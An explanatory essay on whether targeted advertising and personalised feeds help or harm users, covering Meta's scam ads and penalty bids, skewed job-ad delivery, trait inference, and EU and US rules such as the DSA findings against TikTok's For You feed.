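In spring 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, offering each a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate their account for a month. Some of those who accepted were later paid if they stayed off, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. They estimated that the median user without ads would give up Facebook for a month for $31.95, and the median user with ads for $31.04.

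The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ranges from ads lowering Facebook's value by $3.06 a month to ads raising it by $1.25. Even a $3.06 loss is small compared with the $16.10 a month that Facebook then earned per user in the United States and Canada, though it is close to the worldwide average of $3.18.

People shown ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. By that measure, ads made the site worse, but they made no clear difference to how much money people would accept to give it up.

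The experiment compared targeted ads with no ads, so it can't show whether targeted ads are better for people than untargeted ones. It also removed ads for a few people while everyone else's ads kept the service free. And it measured how much people valued Facebook, which may not change much when someone buys a bad product there. A co-author's slides on *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* list purchases after a click among the things a full analysis would have to add.

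A median can also hide serious harm to a minority. If ads cost one user in fifty her savings and did nothing to the rest, the median would still be about $31. Four of the seven authors were Meta employees, and another had worked there during the research.

### Better than a random ad, worse than a search

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2023), in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, had participants visit randomly selected websites on their own computers and send in the links behind the ads they saw. The researchers then searched online for competing products. A week later, each participant judged products from their own ads, products from the searches, and random products from other people's ads.

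About 490 people took part in each of two experiments, a year apart. In both, the ads were more likely than the search results to lead to low-quality sellers, and identical products cost more through the ads. Jiang's *Discussion* of the paper puts the average price gap between advertised products and comparable ones from the searches at 8.5% in the first experiment and 25% in the second.

With a 25% price gap, headphones that cost $40 through a search cost $50 through an ad. If Marta would pay up to $60, her consumer surplus is $20 from the search and $10 from the ad. The ad serves her better only if avoiding the time and trouble of searching is worth more than $10 to her.

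Participants were more willing to buy products from ads targeted at them than random products, because they found the targeted products more relevant. But in the second experiment, this advantage came from products they had already searched for, so the ads may not have saved them much effort. Estimated consumer surplus was lowest for the random products. It was slightly higher for search results than for targeted ads, after accounting for seller quality.

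Whether these ads served people depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would have searched anyway probably did worse by clicking. But an ad might help most when it shows people a product they have never heard of, because they can't search for it. The study also recorded only what participants said they would buy. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues caution that the results come from display ads in a desktop browser and may not apply to social media.

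They also found that large sellers dominated the search results, so display ads may help small sellers reach buyers. *Benefits of Tailored Advertising*, by the NAI, a trade body for advertising technology companies, cites a survey in which 70% of small businesses paid for tailored ads. That shows that sellers want the ads, but it doesn't show that buyers benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from a 2024 study by Deisenroth and colleagues, which found that a drop in the effectiveness of digital ads led to higher prices and more concentrated markets in the United States.

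The evidence on whether limits on ad targeting harm free services is mixed. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite one study in which the European Union's privacy law had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of content on European news sites, and another in which Apple's limits on tracking had a negligible, temporary effect on apps. But Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the European law took effect. That law imposed many duties besides limits on advertising, so those limits can't account for the whole loss.

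### When the likeliest customer is vulnerable

Suppose an online casino will pay $50 for each new customer who deposits money. If an ordinary user has a 0.1% chance of doing so, a thousand views of the ad are worth $50 to the casino. If people who are trying to give up gambling have a 1% chance, a thousand views by them are worth $500. The casino will win many more auctions to show ads to the second group, even if no one at the casino or the platform decided to target them. A lender could reach people behind on their rent in the same way, and a diet company could reach people with eating disorders.

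*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) provides the best measurement of who sees harmful or unpleasant ads on Facebook. The researchers collected more than 32,000 ads from 132 users over three months and asked the users about them. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see the kinds of ads participants found problematic, such as clickbait and deceptive offers. Advertisers had not specified a particular audience for 22% of the problematic ads, which suggests that Facebook's delivery system was partly responsible for the disparity.

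This is evidence of exposure from a small panel. It doesn't show that older users clicked more or lost money, and most older people aren't vulnerable in the way a recovering gambler is. To test the casino example, researchers would have to know which participants had a gambling problem and compare the ads they saw with the ads seen by similar people who didn't.

The evidence of harm from diet ads is more direct. Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed people with histories of disordered eating, who said that weight-loss ads lowered their self-esteem and made them more anxious about food and exercise. But we can't tell from interviews how common such harm is, or how many of the ads would have appeared without targeting.

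Facebook lets people ask for fewer ads about gambling or weight loss. That could help those who know about the setting, but few people use such controls, and someone who is relapsing may be the least likely to look for one.

### From one scam to the next

People who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads, according to internal Meta documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described in November 2025 (full story in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Ordinary personalisation causes this. If someone clicks on a fake investment ad, the system treats the click as a sign of interest in investing and shows them more ads that people with that interest tend to click.

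In December 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Meta had more than three billion daily users, so each saw between four and five of these ads a day on average. The ads brought in about $7 billion a year, according to another document. Meta also projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods.

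Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. A lower threshold would stop more fraud but also ban more honest businesses. If the predictions are calibrated, banning 1,000 advertisers with an 80% score would remove 800 fraudsters and 200 honest businesses. Meta instead made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction, a measure it called "penalty bids".

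In a hypothetical auction, a scammer bids $10 a click against an honest ad worth $60 per thousand views, and the penalty halves the value of the scammer's bid.

| | Marta, before she has clicked a scam ad | Marta, after she has clicked one |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click probability | 1% | 4% |
| Scam ad's value per 1,000 views | $100 | $400 |
| Value after the penalty | $50 | $200 |
| Winner | Honest ad | Scam ad |

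The penalty keeps the scam away from Marta only until she has fallen for a scam. It also makes each scam ad that gets through more profitable for the platform, because in a second-price auction the scammer would pay $3 a click instead of $1.50. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company's tests after it introduced penalty bids showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall, so the policy seems to have reduced scams at some cost to Meta.

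Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's approach. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta later said it had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. That figure is hard to compare with the 15 billion a day, which counts views rather than ads. An ad removed before anyone reported it may still have reached thousands of people.

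A second Reuters story, from December 2025, suggests that exposure to scam ads depends heavily on how hard a company tries to prevent it. Horwitz and Tham reported that an anti-fraud team at Meta cut the share of its Chinese ad revenue that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% in half a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone replied that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had not ordered its closure. Verifying every advertiser would cost Meta about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, according to The Next Web (2026).

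Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, alleging that its algorithms steer scam ads towards vulnerable people, including those who have clicked on such ads before (BLB&G, *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first state to bring such a case. Meta called that suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

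Meta has also won cases. In June 2026 a federal judge threw out a suit over fraudulent property ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026). Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that another suit, over investment scams, failed because federal securities law barred the claims. That ruling doesn't depend on whether the ads harmed anyone.

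On 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads, which had appeared billions of times in the European Union. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists inadequate tools for reporting such ads among the failures. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them before any decision on a fine.

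Scams cost their victims money, but it's unclear how much of the loss is due to targeting. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, including those that began with a message or a fake profile rather than an ad, according to Federal Trade Commission (FTC) figures in Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). People who bought something through a scam ad on social media reported losing $95 million, according to FTC figures in ABC7 San Francisco's *Americans lost $95M via social media ads* (2026). That narrower figure wouldn't include money put into fake investments, and many victims never report their losses.

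Meta's documents link clicking on a scam ad to being shown more of them, but the reporting doesn't show how strong the link is. Meta could measure it by ignoring clicks on suspected scams when it chooses ads for a random half of its users, then comparing how many scam ads each half sees and reports.

### Who sees the job ad

Targeting can also harm people by keeping an ad from them. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested whether this happens on Facebook even when an advertiser targets everyone. They ran pairs of ads at the same time, with the same budget and audience. Only the content differed, so any difference in who saw the ads had to come from how Facebook's delivery system and people responded to that content.

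Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% men, and ads about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% women. To test whether users' reactions caused this skew, the researchers made the images almost completely transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. The skew remained, which suggests that Facebook's software was classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

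Job ads showed the same pattern. Ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75% Black. Facebook reported viewers' region but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records to build audiences with white people in some regions and Black people in others, then swapped the regions to check the result.

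Prices can also skew who sees an ad. When more advertisers compete to reach women, showing ads to women costs more, so an advertiser with a small budget reaches more men.

These experiments are strong evidence of unequal exposure. They don't show how many women would have applied for the lumber jobs, and a model's prediction that fewer would apply might be correct. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) dealt with part of this objection by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications, such as delivering for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook still showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, but they found no such skew on LinkedIn. To measure the loss of welfare, researchers would have to follow people through to applications, job offers and pay.

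In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to build the Variance Reduction System for housing ads. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares their mix of sexes and estimated races with the mix in the audience the advertiser chose. If women make up 50% of that audience but only 35% of the views so far, the system adjusts the ad's bids to narrow the gap, then measures again. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap to 10% or less by sex for 91.7% of the housing ads covered by the target, and by estimated race for 81% of them. Meta later extended the system to US job and credit ads.

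*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana et al., 2025) found that the system reduced the skew but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement counted views rather than people, and a platform could meet its terms by showing an ad to fewer men without showing it to more women.

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep the system running, although the law against housing discrimination still applies. The remedy also didn't cover other countries. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France concluded that Facebook's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex.

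### Traits that people never disclosed

To correct a racial skew, Meta had to estimate the race of people who had never stated it, using their surnames and where they lived. Ordinary behaviour can reveal other traits too. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied more than 58,000 volunteers who shared their Facebook likes and answered questions about themselves. The researchers condensed each person's likes into a short list of numbers, much as matrix factorisation does, and used those numbers to predict the answers.

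The model correctly distinguished a gay man from a straight man in 88% of pairs, a Black American from a white American in 95%, and a Democrat from a Republican in 85%. Few of the clues were obvious, and fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages.

Telling which of two people has a trait is easier than finding the people who have it in a large group. Suppose that 50 people in a thousand have the trait, and a model flags 80% of them along with 20% of everybody else. It flags 40 people correctly and 190 wrongly, so about one in six of those it flags has the trait. An advertiser may be happy with that, since it is more than three times the rate expected from choosing people at random. The 190 may just find the ads puzzling, but in some countries a false guess about someone's sexuality could be dangerous.

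Facebook once directly offered advertisers many such guesses. Cabañas, Cuevas and Cuevas (2018) found that Facebook had assigned 73% of its users in the European Union potentially sensitive interests, on subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In January 2022, Meta removed thousands of targeting options on sensitive subjects.

A model can still find the people a label described after the label is removed. In 2023, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had given Facebook its customers' email addresses so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million but did not admit wrongdoing. The list identified people who had sought counselling, and a lookalike audience built from it could reach others who had never told anyone they were struggling.

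The evidence here is strongest for the ability to predict. The labels show that Facebook also used such predictions for advertising, and in the BetterHelp case, the FTC said that ads chosen this way brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. This doesn't show whether those customers were worse off. Some may have found help they needed and would have chosen to see the ad, even if they would have objected to how they were targeted.

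## What does the law require of platforms that infer preferences?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the feeds and ads people see in the European Union, and has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. It bans a few kinds of targeted advertising, but mostly it regulates how companies choose what to show.

| Article | Which platforms | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Online platforms | Explain why a person is seeing an ad; show no ads based on profiling with sensitive data |
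| 27 | Online platforms with recommenders | Explain the main ranking parameters; make any choice between feeds easy to reach |
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors | Keep minors safe; show them no ads based on profiling |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess the risks that their design creates, every year |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
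| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Article 19, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), exempts small companies from Articles 26 to 28 unless their platforms are very large.

Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most important criteria and explain their relative importance, but they don't have to publish numerical weights. A platform could say that comments matter more than likes without revealing whether a comment counts for two likes or thirty, which can change which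 of two posts ranks higher.

The ban on ads that use sensitive data covers information about a person's race, religion or health, among other things, according to Tech Policy Press' *No Perfect Solution to Platform Profiling Under Digital Services Act*. The ban is easiest to apply when an advertiser picks a label such as "diabetes". A lookalike audience is harder to judge, because a model can find people with a health condition without anyone naming it. The rule for minors is simpler. If a platform is reasonably certain that someone is under 18, it can't use profiling to choose their ads at all, though it can still show an ad for trainers beside a football video.

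### Feeds without profiling

EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including by predicting their preferences, interests or behaviour. A personalised preference model does this, so the feed required under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act cannot use one.

Companies can decide what to offer instead of a profiled feed. They typically show friends' posts in chronological order, according to BPCC, a British-Polish chamber of commerce. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) advises platforms to present the options equally and not to nudge people towards the profiled one. It also says platforms should stop collecting data to profile people while they are using the non-profiled feed.

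Some of these duties are in dispute. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, filed a complaint against YouTube in March 2026 under Article 38 and Article 27(3), which requires the switch between feeds to be "directly and easily accessible". Amazon asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform, or at least its duty to offer a recommender without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025 (CURIA, 2025).

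A feed without profiling would stop Marta's midnight clicks from filling the page with celebrity clips, but it would also stop the site from finding her a Portuguese teacher she has never heard of. Article 38 entitles her to a feed that ignores her behaviour, but it doesn't require the site to offer one that learns from what she says she wants.

There is little public data on how many people use these feeds. *Amusing or addictive?* (Ammon News, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only a fifth said they would turn off personalised recommendations if given the option. The same share of TikTok's 170 million EU users would be 34 million people.

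Actual use could be much lower, because few people use ranking controls on the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed. At 2%, for example, the figure for TikTok would be 3.4 million. But about a quarter of the American X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using the chronological feed when it began. X puts that feed in a tab beside the ranked one, so people don't have to search the settings for it. Those users were paid volunteers, so they may not be typical.

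### TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act leave more to judgement than the others. Under Article 34, a very large platform must look for "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and must specifically consider the design of its recommender.

On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces these articles, preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA through the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed. The more a person interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

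The European Commission's main complaint about TikTok's For You feed concerns implicit feedback. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). But a person can keep watching such videos out of distress, and their viewing time would look the same as that of someone enjoying a hobby.

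The Commission alleges that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its recommender could lead people into rabbit holes, and that its safeguards didn't work. Officials told reporters that TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to vary the feed, were ineffective. They said that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). According to the Commission, "not interested" stops working because TikTok gives viewing time priority over people's choice to see less of something.

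An invented formula shows how that could happen. Suppose a feed scores each kind of video by the number of seconds a person is likely to watch, minus a penalty if they have pressed "not interested". This person is likely to watch diet videos for 30 seconds and cooking videos for 12. Pressing the button takes 24 points off the score for diet videos, but the penalty halves every day.

before pressing: diet 30, cooking 12

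just after pressing: diet 30 − 24 = 6, cooking 12

a day later: diet 30 − 12 = 18, cooking 12

The diet videos are back at the top within a day, although the person hasn't changed their mind. A short-lived penalty suits someone who is tired of a subject for the evening, but it is a poor safeguard for someone trying to avoid it.

Investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They analysed about 20,000 with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The officials argued that each video could look harmless alone but cause harm through repetition. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results. Independent audits have found that TikTok narrows its feed much more for some subjects than for others.

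TikTok's 2025 risk report helps to explain the first alleged failure. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok recognises in it that repeated exposure to permitted videos can harm well-being. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category that also covers extended use and social comparison. It rated the category "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. Its evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether it works. A better measure would be how often people get a fifth video in a row on the same theme.

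TikTok may have had the means to measure this. Martin cites Bloomberg reporting that the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death what the changes would have achieved for him, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, the kind of evidence Isola found missing from the report.

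### What the Commission wants TikTok to change

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

The demand about viewing time could conflict with the demand about explicit preferences. Platforms such as Facebook predict most people's survey answers from the main model's estimates of their behaviour, which can include how long they will watch a video. A strict ban on using viewing time could therefore make it harder to estimate what people would say they want. A narrower rule might let a platform use viewing time to predict survey answers but not to promote a video directly.

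TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can examine the European Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue, so outsiders can't calculate the maximum fine. The Commission still described the finding as preliminary in a post on 30 November (European Commission, 2026).

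### Two cases about addictive design

The November findings concern what TikTok recommends. An earlier set, from 6 February 2026, concerns features that keep people watching, such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, as well as the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), these features can put people into "autopilot mode". In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, they make a session more moreish without making the videos better.

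The Commission also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It found TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. TikTok called these findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

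In July 2026 the Commission said that the addictive designs of Facebook and Instagram also violate the DSA (Moon (2026), in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). That month it issued more preliminary findings against TikTok, on the protection of minors.

### Rules that the EU has yet to adopt

The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and restrict access for those under 15, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. It would also limit the use of implicit feedback in minors' feeds. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision.

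Accounts of that provision differ. Martin reports that platforms couldn't rely "solely" on engagement to recommend content to children. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, writes that recommenders would have to drop implicit engagement signals for minors. A platform could meet the first version by adding a small weight for survey answers while still ranking mainly by viewing time, but it would have to build a different recommender to meet the second.

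The Digital Fairness Act, still forthcoming in early November, is a consumer protection law that would cover adults as well as children. Isola expects it may require companies to give people accessible controls to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) notes that the Digital Fairness Act is likely to address many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act, adding to the child-protection duties already in the DSA.

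### Free speech and feeds in the United States

American legislators have concentrated on children. California's Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, bans "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent gives verified consent. It limits such feeds to one hour a day by default and requires platforms to let parents make a non-personalised feed the default. New York passed a similar law the same year.

TikTok, Meta and Google each sued California in November 2025. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) describes TikTok's argument that the For You feed is its own editorial speech, much like a newspaper's choice of stories. The company also argues that people need help finding videos because, by its count, Americans uploaded more than 7 billion in 2025, far more than anyone could sift through.

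In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block the personalised-feed rules, and TikTok has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Courts have blocked other parts of the law, including limits on notifications to minors and a default that hides like counts. From January 2027, apps will have to check whether their Californian users are adults.

The outcome may depend on whether a recommender expresses the platform's choices or its users'. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that the Constitution protects a platform's editorial choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them. But it expressly left open whether this protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour. If TikTok argues that its feed simply gives people what their behaviour shows they want, the feed looks less like TikTok's own speech, but emphasising its editorial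 judgement makes it harder to argue that users chose what they saw. The feed involves both, since TikTok predicts behaviour but also decides which predictions count and which videos to suppress.

Plaintiffs in other American cases seek to hold companies responsible for the effects of their designs. At a 2026 trial in Los Angeles, technology companies faced accusations of building "addiction machines". TikTok also reached a settlement in Alabama. European officials said the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case.

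Australia's proposed "my feed, my way" plan, announced by September 2026, would make social media companies let users of any age opt out of algorithmic recommendations and see mainly friends, family and pages they follow. The plan resembles Article 38, so it would probably have the same low uptake. Lisa Harrison of Flinders University expects people who switch to find their new feeds quieter.

### Whose judgement should count?

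One objection to these rules is that regulators are replacing people's choices with their own judgement. The videos in the TikTok case were legal, and one official called them the "least harmful" category. Someone who watches forty videos about weight loss may have an eating disorder, or may be following a doctor's advice and finding the videos encouraging. Barhebréus acknowledges in *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny* that deciding which features are addictive requires "complex judgements about user autonomy".

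Some of the rules give people's stated choices more force. If someone presses "not interested" on a diet video but keeps getting more because they lingered on one, the platform has overruled their stated choice. Making the button work, and making it easy to find the switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling, give people more say without requiring an official to decide what they should watch.

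This reply is weaker for a ban on using viewing time. Many people never press a button, so their behaviour is nearly all the site knows about them. Without viewing time, the site would have to rely more on likes, which can also draw people into rabbit holes, or on what is popular with other users. Some people would get a feed that suits them less, without asking for the change.

The reply doesn't work at all for compulsory breaks, which would also interrupt people who are content with how much they use their phones, as many participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment were. A break that people could switch off in advance, but not with one tap at midnight, would respect more of their choices and still be harder to dismiss than TikTok's current tools.

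Stated choices can also create risk. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for only weight-loss videos, and a recommender that relied on stated preferences would supply them. Article 35 would still require TikTok to reduce the risk, so in that case the law would put the person's well-being ahead of their request.

The American laws that cover children aren't meant to give users' choices more force. In California, parents decide whether a 16-year-old can have a personalised feed, even if she clearly says she wants one.
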